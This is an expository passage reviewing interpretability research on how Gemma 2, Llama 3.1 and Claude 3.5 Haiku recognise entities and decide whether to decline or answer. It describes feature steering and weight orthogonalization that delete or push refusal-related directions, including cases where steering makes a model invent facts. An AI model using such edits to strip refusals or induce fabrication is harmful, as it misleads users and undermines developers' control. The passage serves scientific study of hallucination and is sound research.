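In Gemma 2 2B, the best separation scores rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 and then level off. The best minimum score also rises toward the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that features in early layers are weaker and more specialized, and that features that work across all four types emerge in the middle layers. This is consistent with the recall account, in which early layers must first combine the parts of a name at its last token.

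The chosen features are number 7957 in the layer 13 dictionary for known entities and number 11898 in the layer 15 dictionary for unknown entities. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate them with pairs of similar phrases.

| Known-entity feature is active | Unknown-entity feature is active |
|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Michael Joordan |
| LeBron James | Wilson Brown |
| San Francisco | Anthon |
| 12 Angry Men | 20 Angry Men |
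| Yellow Submarine | Turquoise Submarine |

"20 Angry Men" is better evidence than "Michael Joordan" that the unknown-entity feature does more than detect misspellings, because it contains only ordinary words. It also ends in the same word as the real title, "12 Angry Men", so a feature that distinguishes the two titles at the last token must depend on the combination of words. The two features also respond to types of entity not included in the search for them, such as companies, monuments and invented places, in sentences that a language model wrote. These examples don't show how often the features respond this way.

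Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the features on 800 entities from the held-out test set, using the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and the original labels from the base model. The known-entity feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity feature with an AUROC of 0.745, each averaged over the four types. For a feature that is only ever on or off, the AUROC is 0.5 + s/2, where s is the separation score, so these values correspond to separation scores of about 0.75 and 0.49. The conversion is rough because the AUROC also depends on how strongly the feature activates.

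The unknown-entity feature is the weaker detector, and its response varies widely in strength. Che and Li recorded its raw score on 400 questions about unknown entities. The middle half of the scores lay between 1.5 and 8.5, but the lowest was −8.0 and the highest was 31.7. A feature is inactive when its raw score is negative, so some unknown entities do not activate it. The model may recognize some of these entities even though it could not answer questions about them.

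The features also depend on which name the prompt uses for an entity. Che and Li wrote questions that referred to the same entity by both a common name and a rare one, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F" for a video game. The common names produced higher values of the known-entity feature and more accurate answers. A model can therefore have facts about an entity even when a rare name activates the known-entity feature only weakly.

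### New songs and predictable words

Labels based on a model's answers cannot prove that an entity was absent from its training text, so Ferrando and colleagues also used the titles of 283 songs released after August 2024, which they give as the models' knowledge cutoff. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each with its own pair of features. The table also shows how often each feature is active on words from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages.

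| Model | Known feature, new songs | Unknown feature, new songs | Known feature, web text | Unknown feature, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 76% | 0.2% | 2.6% |

In all three models, the unknown-entity feature was active on far more of the new songs than the known-entity feature was. But in the two Gemma models, the unknown-entity feature was inactive on nearly half of the songs, and in Gemma 2 9B the known-entity feature was active on more than a fifth. Some of these may not be real errors, because a new song can have the same title as an old one, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some titles may overlap with the training data. The test also covers only songs, whose titles are often ordinary phrases. Invented people or cities might give clearer results.

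The features might track predictability rather than recognition. The later words of a famous movie title are easy to predict from the earlier ones, while the last part of an unfamiliar name is hard to predict, so a feature that tracked only predictability could look like one that tracks recognition. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on FineWeb by comparing each feature's activation at a token with the probability the model had assigned to that token. The largest correlation for any feature in any of the models was 0.067.

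Small correlations are weaker evidence here than they seem, because a feature that is active on only 0.5% of tokens is unlikely to correlate strongly with anything across a whole corpus. If the tokens that activated it were 30 percentage points less predictable than average, and token probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.4, the correlation would still be only about 0.05 in magnitude.

The sign of the correlations is more informative. If the unknown-entity features tracked unpredictable tokens, their correlations with probability should be negative. They were 0.000 in Gemma 2 2B, 0.009 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.047 in Llama 3.1 8B. However, Ferrando and colleagues report that tokens that activate these features tend to have lower probabilities than other tokens, so predictability may still play some part. A more direct test would compare known and unknown names whose last tokens are equally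 predictable.

### Other models and dictionaries

The results for Llama 3.1 8B come from a different set of sparse autoencoders, Llama Scope. As in Gemma 2, the best and most general features are in the middle layers. Llama's top unknown-entity feature is at layer 15. Two independently trained dictionaries for two different models therefore contain features with similar functions.

A dictionary is only one way to divide up a model's activations, and another dictionary for the same model might not include these features. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares two Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. The smaller one often lacked features that the experiments needed, such as one whose label mentioned "Croatian" or "Slavic". *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) finds that a larger dictionary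 can add entirely new features, and that some of its other features look like combinations of several features from a smaller one. A different dictionary might split recognition between a feature for people and another for places, and the minimum rule would reject both.

The features in a dictionary can also depend on the random starting point of its training. Che and Li cite Paulo and Belrose (2026), who found such differences between dictionaries trained on the same data. The problem was worst for TopK autoencoders, which Gemma Scope does not use.

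*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looks for features in Gemma 2 that show whether a question is answerable, a related property. The standard search missed good features that worked across several datasets. The same study found no such features in the dictionaries it tried for Llama 3. Because the search can miss features that exist, a null result from Ferrando and colleagues would not have shown that the model had no familiarity signal.

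Researchers can avoid the dictionary by training a probe directly on the residual stream. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* applies both methods to Gemma 2, with Ferrando and colleagues' separation score. It labels individual facts instead of entities, and reads the vector at the end of the prompt instead of the end of the name. A fact counts as known if most of the tokens in the correct answer are among the model's 500 most likely next tokens, and as "forgotten" if most of them are in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary. The features for known facts separated best around layers 6 to 14 of Gemma 2 2B, while those for forgotten facts were weaker and less consistent. Probes showed a similar pattern across layers, which makes it less likely that the signal is an artifact of the dictionary.

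The probes reached a test AUROC of 0.896 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.903 in Gemma 2 9B. In the Pythia models, the AUROC was 0.551 for the 70-million-parameter model, barely above chance, and between 0.842 and 0.857 for the three models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters. The signal seems to appear only above a certain model size, but it did not grow steadily beyond that size. These results probably overstate how well a probe would do in practice, because the labels leave out facts between the two cutoffs, which would be the hardest to classify.

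Invented entities are apparently much easier to detect than obscure real ones. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that a linear method detects fake entities with an AUROC of 1.000 from layer 5 onward. This is far above the unknown-entity feature's 0.745 on real entities, and it occurs earlier than the layer 9 peak. Invented names may differ from real ones in ways that have little to do with recognition, such as unusual combinations of word fragments, so a perfect score on them does not mean that a model can reliably identify what it does not know.

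Features that detect whether a model knows an entity also do not necessarily control its answer. Ferrando and colleagues made the Gemma 2 chat model refuse or invent answers by steering with their features, but the direction that detects fake entities in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* barely changed the model's behavior. Che and Li also cite a Qwen experiment by Vicentino (2026) in which steering with single features did not improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

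### A feature for uncertainty about an answer

A model that recognizes an entity may still answer a particular question about it incorrectly. Ferrando and colleagues therefore ran a second search, this time in chat models, for features that separate correct answers from wrong ones before the model begins to answer. They turned the prompts into questions, such as who directed a movie, and removed every question the model declined to answer.

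Gemma Scope has no dictionaries for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, so they used the chat version of the older Gemma 2B, with a dictionary for the 13th of its 18 layers. They read the vector at the word "model" in the marker that opens the model's turn. This marker follows every question, so its tokens may hold information about the whole question.

The search for known and unknown entities counted how often a feature was active. For uncertainty, Ferrando and colleagues compared how strongly it was active, because a model may be somewhat uncertain even when it answers correctly. They scored each feature with a t-statistic:

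t = (mean activation on correct answers − mean activation on wrong answers) / √(σ_c²/n_c + σ_w²/n_w)

Here σ_c and σ_w are the standard deviations of the activation on correct and wrong answers, and n_c and n_w are the numbers of correct and wrong answers. The same difference in means gives a higher score when the activations vary less within each group and there are more answers. As before, Ferrando and colleagues chose the features whose lowest score across entity types was highest. They left out players because Gemma 2B declined to answer almost all questions about them.

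The top feature, which had an AUROC of 0.732, reached an F1 score of 72 with a cutoff chosen on the validation set. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are errors with the share of all errors that the feature flags. How good a score of 72 is depends on how common errors are. If half of the answers were wrong, a rule that flagged every answer would score 67.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that, in ordinary web text, the feature is active on phrases about missing or undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation or a game whose platforms have not yet been announced. The tokens it makes most likely are also related to the unknown. They found similar features in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

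The unknown-entity feature is read at the end of the name, before the model has processed the rest of the question. In "When was the player Wilson Brown born?", it has the same value at "Brown" whatever comes next. The uncertainty feature, by contrast, is read after the whole question, so it can be low when a user asks who recorded a song and high when the user asks which album the song is on.

This may make the uncertainty feature more useful for predicting hallucinations about familiar entities, where recognition does not signal an error. But the feature may work partly because it tracks how hard the type of question is. Models probably make more errors on a city's elevation than on its country, so a feature that responded only to hard types of question would separate correct answers from wrong ones without any information about the entity. Taking the minimum across entity types does not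 rule this out, since every type has easy and hard attributes. Comparing answers to the same question about different entities, such as the elevation of a hundred cities, would show how much of the signal comes from the entity.

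## What the Gemma 2 features do to attention and refusal

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the two features influence Gemma 2's behavior. They changed the features and measured how often the chat model declined to answer and how strongly the heads that extract attributes attended to the entity's name.

### Steering toward refusal

To test refusal, Ferrando and colleagues gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B a set of 100 questions about unknown entities. They searched its responses for common refusal phrases, such as a statement that the model has no access to real-time information. Without intervention, the model refused some questions about each type of entity and answered the rest.

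They then steered with each feature at the last token of the name and at the tokens after the question that close the user's turn. They used a validation set to choose a coefficient α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of an ordinary residual stream vector in those layers. As a control, they steered with ten random features at the same layer and strength.

Steering with the unknown-entity feature brought refusals close to 100% for all four entity types. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Steering with the known-entity feature lowered refusals only slightly, but it could make the model invent facts. The unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist, but the steered model answered it.

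Che and Li repeated the experiment with the unknown-entity feature on 400 questions, with α set to 400. Refusals rose from 33.0% to 79.0%, with increases of 42 to 52 percentage points for each type of entity. Part of the gap between 79% and "close to 100%" comes from the two studies counting refusals differently. When Che and Li applied the original study's phrase matching to the same steered responses, 92.3% counted as refusals. For the 79% figure, they used a language model to judge the responses, and it counted any response that supplied an answer as an answer, however hedged.

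The responses also change unevenly with α, as Ferrando and colleagues show by asking where Leo Barnhorst, a player the model does not know, was born.

| α | Response of Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|
| 0 | Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | Germany |
| 200 and 300 | has no access to real-time information |
| 400 | could not find any information about him |
| 500 | describes him as a professional soccer player |
| 600 | cannot give details about his birthplace |
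| 700 | asks for the correct spelling of the name |
| 800 to 1,000 | changes the name to "Leo Barnhart", a soccer player |

The response at 500 is within the main experiment's range, yet it contains a claim about the player. This is only one question, but it suggests that the push disturbs the model in ways besides making it decline.

### Deleting the direction from the weights

Steering adds a direction, so Ferrando and colleagues also tried removing one. They took the method, weight orthogonalization, from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who had used it to study refusals of harmful requests. It changes every matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

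W → W − W dᵀ d

Here d is the feature's direction, written as a row vector and scaled to length 1, and dᵀ is the same vector written as a column. Each row of W is a vector that the matrix can add to the stream. W dᵀ gives one number per row, which measures how far that row points along d. Multiplying by d turns each number back into a vector along d, and the subtraction removes that vector from the row.

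Suppose the stream has only two dimensions, d is (0.6, 0.8) and one row of W is (2, 1). The row's component along d is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along d is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. After every such matrix is changed this way, no part of the network can write along d at any layer or token.

With the unknown-entity direction d deleted, the model declined far fewer of the 100 questions. This is better evidence than steering that the model depends on d, because deletion has no coefficient and does not push the vectors to unusual lengths. But deleting d also weakens the features that overlap with it, and some must, because the dictionary has many more features than the stream has dimensions. The ten random features control only for steering. Deleting random directions in the same way would show how much of the drop is specific to d.

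### The heads that extract attributes

To find the heads that extract attributes in Gemma 2, Ferrando and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt about a known entity and saved its internal vectors. They then ran it on the same kind of prompt about an unknown entity, replaced one vector with the saved one, and checked whether the answer moved toward that of the known entity. If the known player's team is the Lakers and the answer for the unknown player is the Warriors, the measure is

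share recovered = (Lakers score − Warriors score, patched run) / (Lakers score − Warriors score, known run)

where the scores are logits, the raw values that the model converts into probabilities. A share of 1 means that the patched vector was enough to restore the preference for the Lakers in full.

Two attention heads in Gemma 2 2B mattered across entity types, L18H5 (layer 18, head 5) and L20H3 (layer 20, head 3). For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, L18H5's most promoted tokens included "Clippers" and "Raptors", and L20H3's included "NBA" and "basketball". For the song "Boombastic", both heads promoted "reggae" and "Jamaican". Both heads also attended more to the last token of the name when the entity was known.

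### How a signal at the name can lower attention

An attention head computes a query q from the vector at the final position, and this query depends on the question. It also computes a key k from the vector at each position it can attend to. The head's score for a position is the inner product of q and that position's k, divided by a constant that the example below leaves out. The familiarity signal can affect this score through the key, as follows.

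1. By layer 15, the unknown-entity feature is active at the last token of an unfamiliar name, so the vector there contains some amount f of the direction d.
2. A head in a later layer multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W_K to get the key, so the feature adds f · dW_K to the key.
3. The score for the name therefore changes by f times the inner product of q and dW_K. If that product is negative, the score falls as the feature becomes more active.
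4. The head turns its scores into weights with the softmax function, in which the weight of position i is exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all positions.
5. A lower weight on the name means that fewer of the entity's attributes reach the final position.

In an invented example with two-dimensional vectors, the query is (2, 1) and the key at the name is (1, 1), which gives a score of 3. If the unknown-entity feature adds (−1, −0.5) to the key, the score becomes 2 × 0 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the known-entity feature adds (0.25, 0) instead, the score becomes 3.5. The other positions keep their scores.

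| Position | No feature | Unknown-entity feature | Known-entity feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the prompt | score 2.0, weight 24% | score 2.0, weight 63% | score 2.0, weight 17% |
| Last token of the name | score 3.0, weight 67% | score 0.5, weight 14% | score 3.5, weight 77% |
| Relation word | score 1.0, weight 9% | score 1.0, weight 23% | score 1.0, weight 6% |

If the name would add 10 points to the correct team's logit at full attention weight, the head now adds 1.4 points instead of 6.7. The lost attention goes to other positions, here mostly the first token, which contains no information about the entity. The final position does not have to contain information about whether the name is familiar, because the key already contains it.

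Ferrando and colleagues tested this account by steering only at the last token of the name and measuring attention in the heads downstream. Steering with the unknown-entity feature lowered attention to the names of known entities, and the known-entity feature raised attention to the names of unknown ones. The change was largest in the heads that extract attributes. They also compared each feature with ten random features on 100 prompts, with α set to 100 for the Gemma models and 20 for Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows in how many of the ten comparisons the entity feature's average change in the expected direction was significantly larger than the random feature's.

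| Model | Known-entity feature raises attention | Unknown-entity feature lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The best unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 9B therefore had little effect on attention, though the second-best one passed 9 of 10 comparisons. These tests show that the effects differ from those of random features, but the effects may still be small.

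The lower coefficient makes this a more natural test than the refusal experiment. Che and Li calculate that each unit of α raises the raw score of the unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B by about 0.28. An α of 100 would then raise it by about 28, close to the highest score they recorded without steering, 31.7. The steered feature is roughly as active as it would be on an extreme but real name.

But the experiment does not isolate the keys. Steering at layer 15 also changes what the heads in layers 15 to 17 read from the name, and those heads could carry the change to the final position and alter the query. Replacing only the keys of L18H5 and L20H3 would separate the effect of the keys from that of the query.

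### Whether lower attention causes refusal

The attention and refusal results are consistent, since it is reasonable for a model to decline when it cannot retrieve facts about a name. But Ferrando and colleagues measured the two effects separately, and other experiments suggest that the attention effect accounts for only part of the refusals.

In the refusal experiment, they also steered at the tokens that close the user's turn, the last of which is where the model predicts the first word of its response. Steering there can change the response without involving attention to the name. Che and Li set the unknown-entity feature only at the last token of the name, to 117.8, the value it reaches there under full steering. Refusals rose by 12 points, from 37% to 49%, compared with 46 points under full steering in a separate sample of questions. So roughly three quarters of the effect depends on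 the later tokens.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reports a more drastic test. It zeroes the output of every attention sublayer from layer 17 to layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, which removes the contributions of both L18H5 and L20H3. Refusals on 20 questions about invented entities rose from 60% to 75%. The gating account predicts an increase, but this one amounts to three questions. The model still answered 95% of the questions about real entities correctly. For those entities, the facts must have reached the final position before layer 17, so the two heads were not essential to recalling them.

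### Asking the model whether it knows

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether the features affect what the model reports about its own knowledge. They asked it questions such as "Are you sure you know the movie 12 Angry Men? Answer yes or no." and measured how strongly it leaned toward "Yes" by subtracting the logit of "No" from the logit of "Yes".

Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced the difference between "Yes" and "No" for known entities, and steering with the known-entity feature increased it for unknown ones. The paper describes the effect as slight and reports a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B. Without steering, the model already leaned toward "Yes" for unknown entities, so its answer is a poor guide to whether it recognizes a name, even though its internal features carry that information.

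The test also doesn't show whether the features shifted the model's estimate of its own knowledge or only made "Yes" or "No" more likely in answer to any question about the name. Steering the model on a question unrelated to knowledge, such as whether the name contains two words, would distinguish these possibilities.

### Steering at ordinary strengths

The refusal experiment sets α to twice the norm of the residual stream, which is very large. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) measures steering strength relative to the typical scale of activations, and uses 0.4 as a good compromise between a visible effect and coherent text. Steering in the refusal experiment is about five times as strong on that scale, though the models and features differ.

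Steering this strongly has side effects. If the added vector d is at right angles to the original vector x and twice as long, their sum is √5, or about 2.24, times as long as x. Gemma 2 rescales this sum before each sublayer, which shrinks x, including what it encodes about the entity's attributes, to about 45% of its usual size. Random features added at the same strength cause the same shrinkage, so they control for it, but they can't show what the unknown-entity feature does at its ordinary strength.

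Che and Li tested that directly. On 400 questions about unknown entities, they set the feature at the last token of the name to 15.5, about the 95th percentile of its natural values. Refusals rose by 1.5 points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). They also fitted a refusal direction separately, and setting it to a typical value for prompts that the model refuses raised refusals by 29 points. An edit within the natural range can therefore change behavior if it uses the right direction.

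They also exchanged feature values between questions, pairing 148 questions about known entities with questions of the same type about unknown ones. Gemma 2 2B declined to answer 30% of the known-entity questions and 58% of the unknown-entity questions, a gap of about 28 points. Installation copies the feature's value from the unknown entity's question into the known entity's, and removal copies it the other way. Each result is the share of this gap that the exchange produces or eliminates.

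For comparison, Che and Li did the same with a dense direction. This direction is the difference between the average vectors of known and unknown entities, so it requires no dictionary. They repeated the dense-direction experiment on 400 pairs in Llama 3.1 8B.

| What they exchanged | Model | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 |
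| Dense direction | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Dense direction | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |

The two features account for little of the gap, and none of the four effects is statistically distinguishable from zero. But with only 148 pairs, the test is too imprecise to rule out a moderate role. For example, the interval for installing the unknown-entity feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34. Removing the dense direction in Gemma accounts for much more of the gap, which suggests that the model uses information about familiarity at the name but that a single feature captures only part of it.

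The known-entity feature also does not explain why common names produce better answers. On 500 pairs of names for the same entity, accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the common name. Copying the whole vector from the common name's prompt into the rare name's prompt recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

These results may differ from the deletion experiment, in which removing the unknown-entity direction sharply reduced refusals, because deletion acts at every layer and token, while the exchanges act at one token in one layer. Che and Li likewise found that setting their refusal direction to zero at one token lowered refusals by 5 points, while removing it everywhere lowered them by 45. A feature can look unimportant at one token because the same information is available elsewhere. Together, the deletion and exchange results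 suggest that the unknown-entity direction matters somewhere in the network, but that its value at the end of the name contributes little on its own.

Features that detect a concept well are often poor at steering the model. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) separates features that respond to a concept in the input from those that promote it in the output, and finds the first kind relatively ineffective for steering. The search for the two Gemma features scored only their response to names. Of the two, the known-entity feature is the better detector but has less influence on refusals. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reports that a feature in layer 22 was active on 88% of invented entities and no real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times did not change refusals.

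### Why it matters that the features come from the base model

The Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on the base model's activations on pretraining text, so chat training can't have created their features. Because these features also change the chat model's refusals, Ferrando and colleagues argue that chat training repurposed an existing signal.

The argument depends on the features playing the same role in the base and chat models. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reconstructs the refusal direction of a Gemma chat model with a base-model dictionary and with one trained further on chat text. The cosine similarity to the original direction, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.86 for the base-model dictionary and 0.98 for the other. A base-model dictionary thus captures most, but not all, of what matters for refusal in the chat model.

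The steering result also depends on the size of the push. A large enough push along a direction can affect parts of the network that the model does not normally use with it, so refusals under steering do not prove that chat training connected this feature to declining. Deleting the feature gives better evidence for the connection, because it reduces refusals that the chat model produces without steering.

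Other work suggests that chat training adds features as well. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) trains a single dictionary on a base model and its chat version to show which features belong to only one of them. The features found only in the chat model include one for requests with missing information and one, labeled "Knowledge boundaries", that is active when the model lacks access to information. These findings are compatible with chat training also reusing existing features. The model could recognize names using features from pretraining, and get from an unfamiliar name to a refusal partly through features that chat training adds.

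A comparison in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* supports that division. The paper builds a direction from the output weights of cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and measures how far the vector at the end of the question points along it. In the base version of Gemma 2 2B, the vectors for questions about real entities pointed further along this direction than those for questions about invented ones, but in the chat version the order was reversed. The direction was almost identical in the two models, so chat training seems to have changed which questions lead toward a cautious opening.

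Chat models also vary far more in how often they decline to answer than in how much they know. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares small chat models from three developers that answer between 30% and 32% of questions correctly. When asked about events after its training data ends, Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the questions it failed to answer correctly. Qwen3-1.7B declined only about a third, and Gemma 2 2B fell in between.

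## How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default and answers when it recognizes a name

Ferrando and colleagues took lists of known and unknown entities and looked for features that separated them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) instead traces single responses back to the features that produced them. It studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

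In Gemma 2, raising the unknown-entity feature makes the chat model decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead seems to decline by default, and it answers when features for familiar names and topics suppress that default.

### How the researchers trace a response

A language model's neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a separate network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of Claude's MLP sublayers using a dictionary of 30 million features. The transcoder imitates the sublayers' computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a vector that the model has already computed. Researchers can therefore follow how one transcoder feature affects another in a later layer. The replacement model is the version of Claude in which the transcoder's features stand in for the MLP sublayers. The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*,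 introduces the method and tests it on a smaller, 18-layer model.

The replacement model doesn't match Claude exactly. For each prompt, the researchers add error nodes that make up the difference, and nobody can interpret what these nodes contain. They also copy the attention weights from Claude's own run and hold them fixed. Under these conditions, the input to any feature t is a simple sum:

input(t) = Σ activation(s) × weight(s → t) + constant

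The sum runs over every earlier feature s, and error nodes and prompt tokens contribute in the same way. Each term is the direct effect of one item on another. In an attribution graph, the items are nodes and the effects are edges. A positive edge means s helps activate t, and a negative edge means s inhibits it. The researchers remove the nodes that contribute little to the response and group the remaining features by hand according to the kinds of text that activate them.

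A graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers set a group of features in Claude to a multiple of its ordinary activation and observed the response. A strength of +5× means five times the ordinary level, and −10× means ten times that level with the sign reversed. They chose the groups and their labels before these tests. The procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some agreement between graph and test. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in Claude's actual response as the most important check.

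Anthropic's researchers estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they publish are successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that even for prompts of a few dozen words, a graph takes a few hours of human effort to understand and captures only a fraction of the computation.

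### Michael Batkin and Michael Jordan

Michael Batkin is an invented name. Lindsey and colleagues first gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the markers that format a conversation between a human and an assistant, and the model continued with "pickleball". They consider this reasonable for a text predictor, since such a sentence in the training data usually ends with a sport.

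The researchers then asked the model, in a user message, which sport Batkin plays and told it to answer in one word. The model apologized and wrote that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. It gave a probability of 99.7% to "I", the first word of the apology, so the researchers traced how the model produced that word.

Two pathways compete in the graph. One runs through features related to sports, which promote the names of sports. The other, which is stronger, runs through what Lindsey and colleagues call "can't answer" features. In other text, these are active where the assistant questions the premise of a request or says it has too little information to respond.

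The "can't answer" group has two sources of input:

- Features that are active on conversations between a human and an assistant in general connect to it directly. This input does not depend on what the user asks, which is why Lindsey and colleagues describe declining as the default.
- A group of "unknown name" features adds to it. These receive input from the separate tokens of "Michael Batkin" and from a general feature for first names, so they also seem to become active whenever a name appears.

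The label "unknown name" is based on the group's role in the graph, and its features are active on last names quite consistently. Ferrando and colleagues, by contrast, selected their unknown-entity feature because it was active much more often on unfamiliar names than on familiar ones.

If both groups are active by default, something must suppress them when Claude knows the answer. To find it, Lindsey and colleagues asked the same question about Michael Jordan, and the model answered "Basketball". In this run, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" groups were both at 10% or less of their level on the Batkin question. In the graph, two groups of features inhibit the "can't answer" features. One is specific to Michael Jordan. The other consists of "known answer" and "known entity" features, which are active when a user asks the assistant about something it probably knows. The Jordan features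 also activate this second group.

The word "basketball" also got support from two pathways, one from the Jordan features and a general one from the word "sport" that promoted sports of all kinds. Chughtai and colleagues found that Pythia similarly adds contributions from the subject and the relation. The general pathway can supply a sport for any name, so it would also explain why the model names one for Batkin when something stops it from declining.

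### Changing the features

Lindsey and colleagues tested the account by changing one group at a time.

| Question | Group changed | Strength | Most likely start of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | none | | refusal, 99.7% |
| Batkin | known answer | +5× | "Chess" 51%, "Tennis" 14%, refusal 9% |
| Batkin | can't answer | −10× | "Chess" 39%, "Tennis" 11.5% |
| Batkin | unknown name | −20× | "Chess" 88% |
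| Jordan | none | | "Basketball" 99.9% |
| Jordan | can't answer | +20× | refusal 54%, "Basketball" 34%, "None" 11% |
| Jordan | known answer | −20× | words such as "Hypothetical" and "Underspecified", 91% |
| Jordan | unknown name | +20× | "Basketball" 99% |

The first three changes to the Batkin question made the model invent a sport for Batkin. Raising the "known answer" group also lowered the "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups to about a third of their original level or less, as expected from the graph. On the Jordan question, raising the "can't answer" features made a refusal the most likely response, although "Basketball" still had a third of the probability.

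The result in the last row did not fit the expected pattern. If "unknown name" features promote "can't answer" features, then strongly activating them on the Jordan question should make the model refuse. It did not, and stronger activation disrupted the model before it refused. The "unknown name" features do matter on the Batkin question, where inhibiting them nearly eliminated the refusal. Recognition of Jordan may suppress the "can't answer" features strongly enough to cancel the extra input, or the graph may lack a connection that the real model uses.

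Inhibiting the "known answer" group on the Jordan question also gave a mixed result. If declining is the default, the model should have given its usual apology. Instead, it produced single words that express doubt about the question. The instruction to answer in one word may have influenced this, but it did not have the same effect on the response about Batkin.

Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that the strengths they needed were high compared with the features' ordinary activations, and conclude that their circuit is only part of the explanation. These features are never negative in ordinary use, so no real prompt could produce a strength of −10× or −20×. Such a strength removes the group's contribution and then pushes in the opposite direction. Setting the group to zero would test that contribution more cleanly. Che and Li mention circuit tracing, along with earlier steering work,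 as an example of interventions that can exceed typical activation levels.

The case study also reports no comparison with random features at the same strengths. Random features could plausibly disrupt a refusal, but they would be unlikely to make the model name chess while leaving the rest of its response fluent. Specific results like this one are therefore more convincing than the general loss of the apology. The "can't answer" features raise refusals on Jordan, while the "unknown name" features at the same strength do not, which is evidence that the groups have different effects.

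### Josh Batson and Andrej Karpathy

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly declines to answer the Batkin question, but an intervention can make it hallucinate an answer. Lindsey and colleagues also found that it hallucinates without any intervention when asked for a paper by a particular researcher.

Josh Batson co-wrote the study. When asked to name a paper by him, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologized and wrote that he might be a researcher but it had no reliable information about a specific paper. The graph resembled the one for Batkin. General assistant features and two features for unknown names activated the "can't answer" group, and none of the "known answer" features was active.

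When the researchers raised the "known answer" features to +5×, the model still declined to give a title, but it said Batson had written several papers and was known for work in areas such as computer science. At +15×, it described him as an American author and invented a book called "The Batson Principle".

Andrej Karpathy is a much better known AI researcher. When asked the same question about him, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. The guess was sensible, since Karpathy works on deep learning and the paper is a landmark in that field. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know why the model guessed instead of declining to answer.

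"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features from the Jordan question were also weakly active on the Karpathy question. These features inhibit the "unknown name" and "can't answer" feature groups. The paper's explanation is that Claude recognizes Karpathy's name, which suppresses the refusal even though the model does not know the answer.

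To test this, researchers inhibited the "known answer" features. Without inhibition, the "unknown name" and "can't answer" groups were both at 16% or less of their reference level. Inhibition at −5× raised one group to 63% and the other to 32%, and at −10× they reached 80% and 57%. The model eventually declined to name a paper.

The experiment shows that the "known answer" features can control this response. It is weaker evidence that they caused the original error, because the features were only weakly active, so their ordinary contribution was small, and the test pushed them far below zero. The "known answer" group was at 28% of its Jordan level on the Batkin question, which the model declined, but at no more than 16% on the Karpathy question, which it answered. If the two figures use the same scale, the group's strength cannot explain why the model declined one question and answered the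 other. Features specific to Karpathy might inhibit the refusal directly, as the features specific to Jordan do.

It is also unclear whether Claude lacked an answer. In one of the longer responses that Lindsey and colleagues print for the Karpathy question, Claude first names the ImageNet paper, then corrects itself and says Karpathy is more directly associated with "Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions", a 2015 paper that he did co-write. So the model had stored at least one correct title. On that reading, the "known answer" features were correctly active, and the error arose later, when the model produced a more famous title first. This resembles the extraction failures that Yu and colleagues found, in which a model has the right fact available but gives a competing one.

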